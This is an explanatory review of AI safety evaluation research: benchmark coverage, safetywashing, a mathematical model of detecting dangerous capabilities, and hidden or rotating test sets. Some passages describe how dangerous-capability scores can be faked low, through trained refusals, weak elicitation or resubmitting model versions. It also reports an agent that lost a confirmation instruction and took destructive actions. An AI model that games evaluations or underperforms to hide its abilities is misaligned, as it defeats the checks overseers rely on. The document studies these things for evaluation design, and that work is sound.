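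| Li and colleagues | 40 benchmarks for agents | Keyword search and citations | Six on autonomy and control, none mainly on robustness | Leaves out tests that measure only capability |
| Prandi and colleagues | 194,955 questions from six benchmarks | Mostly popularity with large developers | None on self-replication or evading oversight | No specialised danger tests |
| Emmerson and colleagues | 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks | The researchers' judgement of the best evidence | All four European risks, but unevenly | Chosen to cover those risks |

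The five reviews agree more on the format of existing tests than on what the tests cover. Most public tests use fixed material and simple scoring, in settings much tidier than real use. But the reviews' findings are not fully independent, because their samples overlap. Yu and Prandi both include BBQ and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Yu and Li include several of the same agent benchmarks.

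The reviews disagree most about loss of control. Prandi and colleagues found no coverage of it, while Li and colleagues found six benchmarks. Both findings are correct for the benchmarks each review sampled. The widely advertised benchmarks don't test for loss of control, but a few specialised ones, all from 2025 or 2026, do.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

A benchmark labeled as a safety test can still mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests for this and defines "safetywashing" as presenting a general improvement in ability as progress on safety.

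They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary ability tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K. They put the scores in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Those weights form a vector, PC₁, and model i's general capability score is

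capability_i = (B · PC₁)_i

With three equally weighted tests, for example, each weight would be 1/√3, or about 0.58. A model that scored 1, 1 and 0.5 standard deviations above average would get a combined score of 2.5/√3, or about 1.44. In the real data, the combined score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the ability scores.

Ren and colleagues ranked models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, 81.2% for TruthfulQA, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, which rates conversations. For resistance to human-written attack prompts, the correlation was −31.4%. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability.

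For comparison, they note that the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. This comparison makes the safety benchmarks look more redundant than they were, because a test usually correlates better with a combined score than with another single test. A component that explains 70.8% of the variation has a typical correlation of √0.708, or about 84%, with the tests that went into it. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look much like ordinary ability tests, but Chatbot Arena, at 62.1%, was also measuring something else, possibly a preference for bulleted lists.

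These figures are dated because they come from models of Llama 3's generation, but the method still works. It can also expose misleading claims. BBQ includes some questions that give enough information to answer them correctly, as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with general ability, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented higher scores on them as a safety result.

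### Why a danger test can follow general ability

A strong correlation with general ability is a fault in a benchmark meant to measure safety, because a developer can raise the score just by training a larger model. It is not necessarily a fault in a test of whether a model can do something harmful, because if larger models know more about pathogens, an accurate test of that knowledge will correlate with general ability.

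Ren and colleagues included WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, in their study. They reversed its scores so that knowing less counted as safer, and the biology section had a correlation of −87.5% with general ability. Without the reversal, the correlation is +87.5%, higher than for ETHICS. They considered WMDP an unlikely tool for safetywashing because making a model more capable makes it score as less safe.

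Still, a danger test that measures nothing except general ability could miss an unusual model. Let g be a model's general ability and d its skill at a particular dangerous task. A test score can then be written as

x = a·g + b·d + ε

where a and b show how much each ability affects the score, and ε is random error. Suppose the real danger is the average of g and d, with a threshold of 60. A general model with g = 80 and d = 30 has a danger level of 55, which is below the threshold. A specialised biology model with g = 55 and d = 75 has a danger level of 65, which is above it. A test that measured only g would give them 80 and 55, and get both wrong.

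To check whether a test measures dangerous skill rather than general ability, an evaluator can compare models that are similar in general ability but differ in dangerous skill. For example, an evaluator could remove hazardous knowledge from a model and see whether its WMDP score falls while its MMLU score stays the same. WMDP was designed partly to measure how well such removal works. A correlation between test scores and dangerous skill across ordinary models can't replace this check, because general ability and dangerous skill usually rise together. The correlation also doesn't show where the threshold for danger is, since the rankings could match perfectly whether all the models were harmless or all were dangerous.

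Later work has made these checks more formal. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses a latent factor model to divide each score into a part shared with related tests and a part specific to that test, which includes measurement error. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the same two validity checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks.

Emmerson and colleagues instead make general ability a visible part of the risk score. If s is a model's score for safe behaviour and c is its score on a general capability index, both out of 100, the combined score is

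score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Readers choose the weight w. Suppose a strong model has a behaviour score of s = 81 and a capability score of c = 64, and a weaker one has s = 64 and c = 19. With w = 0, only behaviour counts and the strong model looks safer, 81 to 64, but with w = 0.5 the weaker model looks safer, 72 to 54. The formula makes the assumption about capability easy to see, but general capability is only a rough substitute for a test of a specific danger.

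### Definitions and evidence of validity

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language model benchmarks, which covers ordinary tests as well as safety tests, suggests that many designers don't collect the evidence needed to check what their benchmarks measure. Only 35.2% of the articles compared the new benchmark with others that measured something similar, and only 32.4% included a human baseline. Nobody can tell whether two tests of "biological risk" measure the same thing without comparing them.

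Definitions are another weak point. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues found contested definitions especially common among alignment benchmarks, which often target vague qualities such as "harmlessness". Tests for dangerous capabilities should have less trouble, because an ability such as "can recover this virus from its genetic sequence" is much easier to define. But a score for "biological risk" that combines several abilities has the same problem.

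Alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1% of the sample, so the averages may not apply to tests for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers also had to make many judgement calls. When two people coded the same article, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Whether incentives explain the gaps

If researchers wanted quick publications and companies wanted scores they could advertise, we would expect many cheap tests of familiar risks, which is roughly what the reviews found. But there are at least three other reasons to expect the same pattern.

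The simplest explanation for the focus on known risks is that they are easier to measure. To write a test question, a designer needs to know what failure looks like and how to recognise it. For hateful text, designers have plenty of examples and established ways of grading them. Even designers with unlimited money and no interest in publicity would probably produce more tests of documented risks than of poorly understood ones.

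A fixed test can hardly target unforeseen risks, because nobody has thought of them yet. One of the two benchmarks in this category used language models to write large numbers of test questions, which revealed behaviour its makers had not predicted, including sycophancy. Sycophancy then became a known risk, and Ren and colleagues could include a test of it in their 2024 study. The category will always be nearly empty, because any risk that a test discovers soon moves to another category. It would be more useful to count the projects that search for unforeseen risks and measure their funding.

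Most of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed measure how models behave, such as whether they refuse a request or show bias. The researchers searched for words like "fairness" and "privacy", but not for "capability", "biosecurity" or "cyber". Only a few of the benchmarks clearly test dangerous capabilities, including WMDP, Cybench and CVE-Bench. Such reviews also leave out private tests, which companies and government institutes rely on for some of their most important decisions.

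Even without these problems, the categories don't separate refined versions of old tests from new designs. Yu and colleagues class Cybench as a test of a known risk because hacking is known to be dangerous. By the same logic, the laboratory trial with novices would count as a test of a known risk, even though its design is unusual and expensive. About a dozen of the 33 benchmarks on poorly understood risks involve ways to get around a model's safeguards, which is a well-established line of research. A review could therefore find 81% of tests on known risks whether designers were mostly refining old tests or mostly inventing new ones.

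The number of tests is also a poor measure of effort, because a laboratory trial counts the same as a question set but can cost many times as much.

A test's format is better evidence of the influence of incentives than its subject is. A test for manipulation, for example, doesn't have to consist of a single exchange, and a real manipulator would probably need a long conversation. Yet 68% of the benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues use single exchanges. Publication credit could explain this, since such tests are quick to build and easy for others to run. But they are also cheap, so a researcher with a small budget might choose them whatever the rewards.

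Problems that are well documented but seldom tested for should be the most revealing, because a lack of knowledge can't explain why so few tests exist. Yu and colleagues put only five benchmarks in this group. But their main example is models failing in unfamiliar conditions, which machine learning researchers have studied for years as "robustness", so some of the missing tests may exist in papers whose abstracts don't use the word "safety".

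Li and colleagues describe a clearer gap. When an agent's working memory fills up, its software summarises earlier material and may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Losing an instruction this way has led a real agent to take destructive actions, but none of the benchmarks they surveyed tests for it. However, the report they cite is from 2026 and their survey ended that March, so test builders had little time to respond.

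Some evidence suggests that incentives discourage researchers from refining existing benchmarks. Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale. A fixed set of questions may not need frequent updates, but fewer repositories would probably be stale if researchers got a lot of credit for maintaining old tests. They may get more credit for releasing a new benchmark in a familiar format.

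Solanke reads the fall in new benchmark releases after a peak of 57 in 2023 as a sign that the field is turning to improving existing ones. The stale repositories make that doubtful. Li and colleagues also found that benchmarks for agents grew fastest in 2025, so at least part of the effort seems to have moved to agents.

Bean and colleagues also can't determine how many benchmarks are minor revisions, because they excluded those that only repackaged or slightly altered earlier ones. In their sample, 42.6% of benchmarks reused some data from existing benchmarks, but only 7.7% took all their tasks from another benchmark. Given the exclusion, the true share of minor revisions must be higher than in their sample.

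The six benchmarks on autonomy and control are evidence against a strong version of the incentive argument. A company gains little by advertising that its model is good at copying itself, yet researchers built a test for self-copying. They may have had other incentives, such as grants or attention. They may also have built these tests in 2025 and 2026 because earlier agents were too weak to produce interesting results.

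Ren and colleagues blame incentives directly, arguing that companies present capability improvements as safety progress to improve their image, that researchers do the same to win grants, and that people automatically count work by well-known safety teams as safety progress. These explanations are plausible, but Ren and colleagues measured correlations between scores and did not measure motives.

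### Data that would separate the explanations

A better study would start with a list of test projects that includes abandoned ones and grant proposals that funders rejected, since published benchmarks show only the projects that survived. If researchers often propose unusual tests and funders turn them down, the problem is money. If researchers rarely propose them, the cause is more likely to be difficulty, publication credit or a lack of interest. For each project, the study would need the date, cost, funding source, any ties to AI companies, and whether the test was a revision or a new design.

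The European code offers a natural experiment, because it gave developers a new reason to want tests of four particular risks. Researchers could compare how the number of tests changed for those risks and for others:

effect = (named risks after − named risks before) − (other risks after − other risks before)

If tests of the named risks rose from 10 to 25 a year while tests of other risks rose from 20 to 26, the estimated effect would be 15 − 6, or 9 extra tests a year. That estimate would be convincing only if the two groups had been growing at similar rates before July 2025. The code probably names these risks because experts were already worried about them, and that worry would have led to more tests even without the code.

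Grant decisions could provide a cleaner comparison. Proposals just above a funder's cut-off are probably about as good as those just below it, so differences in what the two groups went on to build would mostly be due to the funding. Few funders support enough evaluation projects in a single round for this to work, so several would have to share their records.

Hacking has much more commercial value than work on pathogens, so comparing tests of the two could also help show whether commercial incentives influence which tests get built. If designers produced many more hacking tests than pathogen tests of similar cost and difficulty, that would suggest such an influence. Matching the tests fairly would be hard, because a hacking exercise can run on ordinary computers and is easier to grade automatically.

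Government tests may offer the most practical comparison with public benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute has little need for publications or sales, so if its tests have the same gaps, the difficulty of building such tests is a more likely cause than incentives. If it has already filled those gaps, public benchmarks could have filled them too. To allow this comparison, the institute could publish the subjects, formats and approximate costs of its private tests without revealing the questions.

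## Dividing effort between improving old tests and building new ones

Anyone who pays for evaluations has a limited budget to divide between improving old tests and building new ones. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models part of this decision mathematically. Its main lesson is that tests at the level AI models have already reached give the most accurate picture of current capabilities, while tests above that level give the best warning about the next model.

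### The detection model

Bova and colleagues put all dangerous capabilities on one scale, with higher numbers for more severe dangers. An AI model has a true level, y_t, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators run tests for many levels, and their estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which the model succeeds. The model always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

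Test sensitivity, r(y), describes how well the tests cover each level. On a very thin slice of the scale, of width du, the tests have a chance r(u) du of detecting that the model has reached it. The estimate ends up at or below some level y only if the tests miss every slice between y and the true level. Multiplying the chances of all those misses gives the distribution of the estimate:

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to y_t

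If the model has crossed a capability threshold y*, the chance that the tests reveal this is

P(detection) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y_t

The integral, R, is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level. The chance of detection is 63% when R is 1, 86% when R is 2 and 95% when R is 3, so the first tests on an untested stretch of the scale raise that chance much more than later ones.

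Tests below the threshold don't count towards R. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is 5 and a fairly weak set of tests covers the whole scale evenly up to 10. The chance of never noticing that the threshold has been crossed is just under 10%. If sensitivity falls almost to nothing above level 6, that chance rises to 40%. The average delay before detection counts only the crossings that are noticed, so its fall from 1.5 levels of progress to 1.27 doesn't mean the tests have improved.

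### Three plans with the same budget

Suppose evaluators already have a sensitivity of 2 at every level below 4 and have 2.2 more units to spread over levels 4 to 6. The threshold is 5, and the best current model is exactly at level 5. Plan A puts nearly all the new units on levels 4 to 5, plan B divides them equally, and plan C puts nearly all of them on levels 5 to 6.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
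|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity from 4 to 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity from 5 to 6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Average underestimate when the model is at 5 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Average underestimate when the model is at 6 | 1.32 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Chance of noticing, at 6, that the model has crossed 5 | 18% | 67% | 86% |

The average underestimate is the integral of P(ŷ ≤ y) from 0 to the model's true level. With a constant sensitivity k, this integral is close to 1/k, so plan A's average underestimate is 0.50 at level 5. The chance of noticing the crossing depends only on the tests between 5 and 6, so for plan A that chance is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%.

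Plan A is more accurate today because half of plan B's new tests are above level 5. The current model is at level 5 and fails all of them, so they add nothing to the current estimate. When the next model reaches level 6, they will be the only tests that can show it has crossed the threshold.

Plan A would also understate progress. If the true level rose from 5 to 6, the average estimate would rise only from 4.50 to 4.68, and evaluators might conclude that progress had almost stopped. Under plan B, the average estimate would rise from 4.23 to 5.14.

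Plan B gives a smaller average error on the next model than plan A if that model has more than about a 38% chance of reaching level 6 instead of staying at 5. Plan C gives the best warning, but with diminishing returns. Moving from A to B raises the chance of detection by 49 percentage points and today's underestimate by 0.27. Moving from B to C raises the chance of detection by about 20 points and the underestimate by another 0.54.

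Tests above the current level are hard to justify when someone has to pay for them, because every model fails them and so they can't rank models. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) advise European regulators to prefer tests that can detect changes in a model's performance. They consider a test less informative if it is too difficult to measure progress. By that standard, plan B's upper tests would look poor until a model was already past the threshold. Mougan and colleagues also suggest starting with cheap tests and using more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. This would save money on running tests, but someone would still have to build the demanding ones before anybody knew they were necessary.

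Plan B could use a harder edition of an existing hacking test, which could cover levels 5 to 6 as well as a new design could and would keep the practical advantages of improving an old test. But if that edition is made to separate today's best models, most of its tasks will be near those models' current level, which is closer to plan A.

### Competition and delay

Bova and colleagues also simulated a set of tests that grows over time. In their simulation of competition, funding for new tests starts high and falls quickly. At first the underestimate shrinks, because the early money has paid for tests above the current level. Then models overtake those tests. Sensitivity drops suddenly, a large underestimate appears just past the threshold, and evaluators have very little chance of detecting the crossing. The early accuracy makes this worse because it could persuade people that they understand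 the dangers well.

The simulation assumes that funding falls, based on economic models in which companies racing to release a technology spend less and less on safety. It therefore shows what would happen if funding fell, but not that competition makes it fall. Evaluators' complaints about having days instead of weeks with new models make the assumption more plausible.

Bova and colleagues advise dividing each period's budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who test only near the current level tend to fall further behind, because they use past underestimates to decide where to test next. Evaluators who test only around a distant threshold can't see models approaching it, and may cut their spending because nothing seems to be happening. If they set the threshold too high, the first harms will come before any warning.

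They also advise evaluators to start early. Suppose a model will reach level 6 in a year, and evaluators want a 90% chance of noticing that it has crossed 5. They need R to be 2.3, or about 0.19 units of sensitivity a month. If they start six months late, they need 0.38 a month. If they can't work faster, their chance of detection falls to 68%. A late start also leaves them with fewer past results to show how quickly the danger is rising, so they are more likely to build tests for the wrong level. Some tests, such as the laboratory trial with novices, are hard to speed up with more money.

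### False alarms

In the model, a test never detects an ability that isn't there. In practice, an AI model can pass by remembering an answer or exploiting a lenient grader. Because the estimate is the highest level passed, one false pass above the AI model's true level makes it too high. If an AI model at level 5 takes ten tests for higher levels, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false pass, the estimate will be too high about 40% of the time. This error is more likely under plans B and C than under plan A because they have more tests above the current level.

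Evaluators could require two passes before raising the estimate, which would cut the chance of a false alarm in this example from 40% to about 9%. But they would then miss some real crossings. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and recommends uplift studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. That is sensible for a single study, but a company that gets many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Bova and colleagues warn that developers close to a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then look for evidence to justify doing so.

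A test's value depends on how differently dangerous and safe models perform on it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares hypothetical ways of getting a model to produce harmful output. If a method works on 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, its result is no evidence either way. If it works on 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur calculates that if a dangerous model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence.

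These rates are invented, but they illustrate a good reason to design new tests even for a familiar risk. Evaluators can learn more from a better way of drawing out the behaviour than from thousands of extra questions in the old format.

### Unknown sensitivity

Evaluators would need to know r(y) to choose between the plans, but they rarely know it. Bova and colleagues examined published tests from METR and from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and concluded that sensitivity is difficult to infer from real results. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied statistical tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

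Evaluators could estimate sensitivity by training several models to have a dangerous ability and counting how many the test detects. If it detected eight out of ten, the estimate of R would be 1.6, but with so few models the 95% range would run from about 0.6 to 3.7, which covers both poor and excellent tests.

Tests above the current level are even harder to check, because no existing model should pass them. A good test for level 6 and a broken one give the same result on a model at level 5. If plan B's real sensitivity between levels 5 and 6 were a quarter of what its designers believed, the chance of noticing the crossing would be 24% instead of 67%. Human experts can show that a task is possible, but not that the software around it gives an AI model a fair chance. This adds to the case for refining familiar tests, whose faults are better known.

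Bova and colleagues suggest writing down in advance what a new test should show if current estimates are right and what it should show if they are too low. A surprisingly high score could still mean either that the danger has risen sharply or that the old tests were missing it. Running the new test on older models would help distinguish between these explanations.

A safety margin could make up for some of this uncertainty, and the European code of practice requires one. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often leave it out. The margin's size would also have to change as models improve. Under plan A, a margin of 0.5 would cancel the average underestimate at level 5 but less than half of the average underestimate at level 6.

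### Whether danger fits on one scale

Scores on ordinary benchmarks partly support the idea of a single scale. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that one component explained 79.4% across twelve benchmarks.

However, when Zhu left out one benchmark and predicted its scores from the others, three factors generally did better than one under the statistical methods that fitted best. On the economic benchmarks he focused on, this advantage disappeared under some other methods. The main factor also followed models' release dates quite closely. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so distinct abilities can improve together.

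Neither analysis focused on tests of dangerous capabilities or could include a risk that nobody tests for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a model can do some difficult tasks well and some easier ones badly. A model could therefore fail a test for a mild danger and still be capable of a severe one.

The scale also ranks dangers by severity, while tests usually rank tasks by difficulty. Bova and colleagues expect severe dangers to be harder for AI models to achieve, which is plausible within one subject. For example, finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw is both harder and more dangerous than exploiting a published one. But there is no obvious way to rank manipulating voters against helping a novice grow a virus. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that abilities can be more dangerous in combination than separately.

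### Risks that are off the scale

A new kind of risk belongs on a separate scale, rather than at a higher level on an existing one. If evaluators have excellent hacking tests and none for manipulation, adding harder hacking tasks won't help them detect manipulation. The model is therefore more useful for deciding when to build harder tests than when to test a new subject.

Bova and colleagues leave the case of several related measures of danger as an open question, but a simple extension gives each risk its own scale. For risk i, let R_i be the total sensitivity between its threshold and the level the next model may reach. Let w_i be the value of noticing a crossing, which is the chance that it happens times the harm that a warning would prevent, and let c_i be the cost of one more unit of sensitivity. The next dollar does the most good where

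(w_i / c_i) × exp(−R_i)

is largest. If R is 3 for hacking and 0 for a new risk, the last term is about 0.05 for hacking and 1 for the new risk. A warning about the new risk could be equally valuable and cost almost 20 times as much per unit of sensitivity, and the new risk would still deserve the next dollar.

This is a strong argument for testing neglected subjects, but it depends on hacking tests having an R of 3. If they all share a blind spot, the true R is lower and another hacking test may be worth more than it seems. The formula also needs estimates of w and c, which are mostly guesswork for a risk that nobody has measured, and it can't be applied to a risk that nobody has thought of.

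Ziosi and colleagues review methods that other industries use to find risks. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a system part by part and ask what would happen if there were "no", "more" or "less" of something. For an AI agent that manages a company's servers, they might use "no" to ask what it does when no human answers its request for approval, and "more" to ask what happens if it starts more copies of itself than anyone intended. Each question could become a test. Another method starts with a harm, such as a regional power cut, and works backwards to possible causes.

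These methods could find risks that no benchmark covers, but they come from industries with simpler and more predictable systems. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the methods may miss harms that arise from complicated interactions. Existing lists of AI risks can reduce blind spots, but may give a false impression of completeness. Incident databases are also incomplete, because they tend to record events that attract attention and can't include harms that haven't happened yet.

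Once a risk has a name, experts can help decide its priority. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over five years. In the study, a catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe if organisations took no additional measures against AI risks. Even with practical safeguards, they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing one.

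If those figures are typical, the experts' probabilities differ by a factor of about four. In the example above, the difference in existing tests changed the value of the next dollar by a factor of 20. How much testing a risk already gets could therefore matter more than its place in the experts' ranking. But Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Some of the categories also overlap, and others, such as competition between developers, cannot be measured by testing an AI model.

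When probabilities are this uncertain, planners can choose a plan that works reasonably well in many possible futures. Ziosi and colleagues mention this approach, called robust decision making, and note that such methods remain largely untested for frontier AI. In the earlier example, it would favour plan B, whose worst average underestimate is 0.86, compared with 1.32 for A and C. Adding a future in which the harm comes from an untested subject would make all three plans look worse, and would justify reserving part of the budget to look for new risks.

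Evaluators can also shift effort between scenarios as results come in. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that gives more trials to scenarios that have serious consequences and show signs of failure. The method finds important failures with fewer trials, but a scenario that gets few trials has barely been examined and should not count as safe.

Evaluators can at least estimate how often testing still turns up risks that nobody has named. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that statisticians developed for problems such as estimating how many animal species remain unseen. In the method's simplest form, if 50 out of 1,000 test sessions each contain a kind of failure seen in no other session, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 5%.

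Li, Hays and colleagues developed a version that lets testers check the result after every session and stop when the risk is low enough. They tried it on records of real programming work by AI agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure.

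This method could help an evaluator decide whether to keep exploring or start improving tests for the failures already found. But it counts a trivial mistake and a catastrophic one equally, and it measures ordinary use, where an ability that only a determined attacker would look for might never appear.

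## Tests that are kept secret or changed over time

The detection model leaves out how developers react to tests. A developer that knows what a test covers can prepare its AI model for exactly that. Evaluators can make this harder by hiding or changing the tasks, but then outsiders can't check the results as easily.

### A game with hidden tasks

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each side knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. The developer may have private tests that the evaluator has never seen, and neither may have thought of some tasks. Society wants a high average score across all the tasks, weighted by importance, while the developer wants a high published score.

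The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds its model before the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the result. If the draw isn't random, the developer knows in advance which tasks will count. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator knows only some of the F tasks, no fixed, published test can guarantee the best outcome for society. Their proof adds an important task that the test omits. The best model for that task doesn't get the top test score, so a developer that wants the top score won't build it.

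This is a worst case. A fixed test may work quite well if the untested skill usually improves along with the tested ones, as often happens when general ability improves.

Hiding the questions and selecting among them at random can improve a model's behavior even in areas the evaluator has no questions about. Suppose an evaluator tests whether models refuse dangerous requests, and has questions in English and Hindi but none in Swahili. If it publishes the questions, the developer has no reason to work on Swahili. If it hides them and says only that it will pick one at random, a developer that considers all three languages equally likely should divide its effort equally among them, assuming that extra effort has diminishing returns. The model's refusals in Swahili should then improve too.

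The method works here because the developer overestimates the evaluator. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most

4B × TV

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's guess about the test is from what matters to society. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they have nothing in common. If Swahili deserves a third of the weight and the developer gives it a 10% chance, with the rest split evenly, TV is 0.23 and the bound is 0.93B. The loss can't exceed B anyway, so this guarantees very little.

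Developers can also find out a lot about an evaluator from its papers, job advertisements and grants. If it employs only hacking experts, keeping its questions secret won't make developers prepare for a test of manipulation.

### Noise and leakage

A score from one random task is too noisy to be useful. If a model's scores vary between tasks with standard deviation σ, the average over k tasks has a variance of about σ²/k, provided the hidden set is much larger than k. But each round of testing shows the developer k more tasks. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) points out that anyone who tests a model through a company's servers has to send the full text of every question, and the company can keep it.

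After the developer has seen m tasks in total, the upper bound on society's loss is

4Bm / (m + F)

The formula assumes that the developer knows all F tasks and starts with a correct view of their importance, which has as much weight as F observations. As the developer sees real test tasks, its view shifts towards the evaluator's habits. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 revealed per round, m is 100 after 10 rounds. The observed tasks then have 100/1,100, or 9%, of the weight in the developer's beliefs, and the bound is 0.36B. In round 34, less than three years into a monthly test, the bound passes B, the largest possible loss, and is no longer informative.

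The true loss may be much smaller than the bound. A slightly tighter version of the same proof replaces the factor of 4 with 2, which would halve the figure after 10 rounds to 0.18B and keep the bound informative until round 100.

The table uses the original bound and a σ of 30 points.

| Tasks per round | Random error in the score | Bound after 10 rounds | First round with no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
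| 1 | 30 points | 0.04B | 334 |
| 10 | About 9 points | 0.36B | 34 |
| 100 | About 3 points | No guarantee | 4 |

Real developers don't know every relevant task and may misjudge which ones matter, so their models could fall short from the first round.

### Adding new kinds of task

Evaluators can replace their questions regularly, as the ordinary benchmark LiveBench does every month. This stops developers from memorising answers, but in the game they still learn which kinds of task the evaluator uses. If every edition covers hacking and virology and none covers manipulation, developers will notice even when the questions are new.

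The evaluator therefore has to keep finding neglected subjects and adding them. In the model, it replaces a share ρ of its task mix each round with tasks around a gap it has found. After t rounds, the original imbalance shrinks to (1 − ρ)^t of its initial size. With a ρ of 0.1, 35% is left after 10 rounds and 12% after 20, plus some error that remains because finding gaps is partly luck. The developer's past observations also go out of date, so the number that are still useful levels off at k/ρ. With the same ρ and a k of 10, that limit is 100, and the bound in the example would stay at or below 0.36B.

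This is a formal argument for new test designs, because developers can keep ignoring anything that a harder version of an old test doesn't measure.

Truong and colleagues checked their theory with simulated developers and 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The tasks required eight skills, and the evaluator knew about four. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its mix, but rose and then fell if it made corrections. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely made corrections, as many public benchmarks do. But the losses from leakage were tiny, at most about 0.006 where task scores run from 0 to 1, and real developers may not behave like simulated ones.

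The theory also gives a best number of tasks per round, which minimises the sum of the variance and the loss:

k* = σρF / (√(ρF) − σ)

With σ at 0.3, ρ at 0.1 and F at 1,000, the formula gives about three tasks. That would leave a random error of about 17 points, far too large for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The formula weights variance and loss equally, but someone testing for danger has good reason to care more about precision.

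Finding the gaps is harder in practice than in the model. In one version of the model, users run into failures and are more likely to complain about severe ones. That is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad answers in Swahili, but someone who got help with growing a pathogen will not complain, and a very rare harm could go unreported until it causes a catastrophe. Truong and colleagues also mention systematic audits of what a test covers, which seem better suited to dangerous capabilities. Adding tests is also slow. HELM, a collection of benchmarks run by Stanford, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

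### When the developer wants a low score

The game assumes that the developer wants a high score, which is often untrue for tests of dangerous capabilities. If society wants models to be bad at every dangerous task and the developer wants a low score, the same proofs apply with a minus sign in front of each score. A developer will remove only the tested knowledge if it knows the questions, and more if it has to guess them.

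Truong and colleagues assume that scores reflect what the model can really do, but low scores are much easier to fake than high ones, because any model can give a wrong answer. A developer could train its model to refuse anything that resembles a question about pathogens. Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't help, because the model would refuse those too. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer that runs the test itself from making too little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

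Random error can also help the developer. If a model's true score is 60, the threshold is 50 and the evaluator draws 10 tasks, the model will score below the threshold about 15% of the time. A developer that can submit five similar versions, each tested on a new draw, has about a 55% chance that at least one will pass. Evaluators should therefore use many tasks when testing for danger, even though this means replacing them sooner.

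Hidden questions are still useful when an outside evaluator controls the test conditions, has a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and can train the model before testing it, as in tune-before-test. Secrecy then prevents the developer from training the model to fail those particular questions.

Hacking raises a different problem, because a developer may want a high score to impress customers. A hidden test would then give it a reason to make the model good at many kinds of hacking, including kinds the evaluator can't test. That would help defenders, but a test meant to measure a dangerous capability would be encouraging developers to increase it.

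### Private questions and public designs

In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues want a benchmark's content, such as its questions and answers, to be private, but its design to be public, meaning the ability it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, comes close to this. Its makers keep current questions secret but publish the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes detailed results from its face recognition tests but keeps the images secret, often even after the tests are over. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards reveal less, giving only broad task categories, and Truong and colleagues rate public trust in them lower.

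Evaluators have good reason to keep test content secret. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming contest problems but none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older answers.

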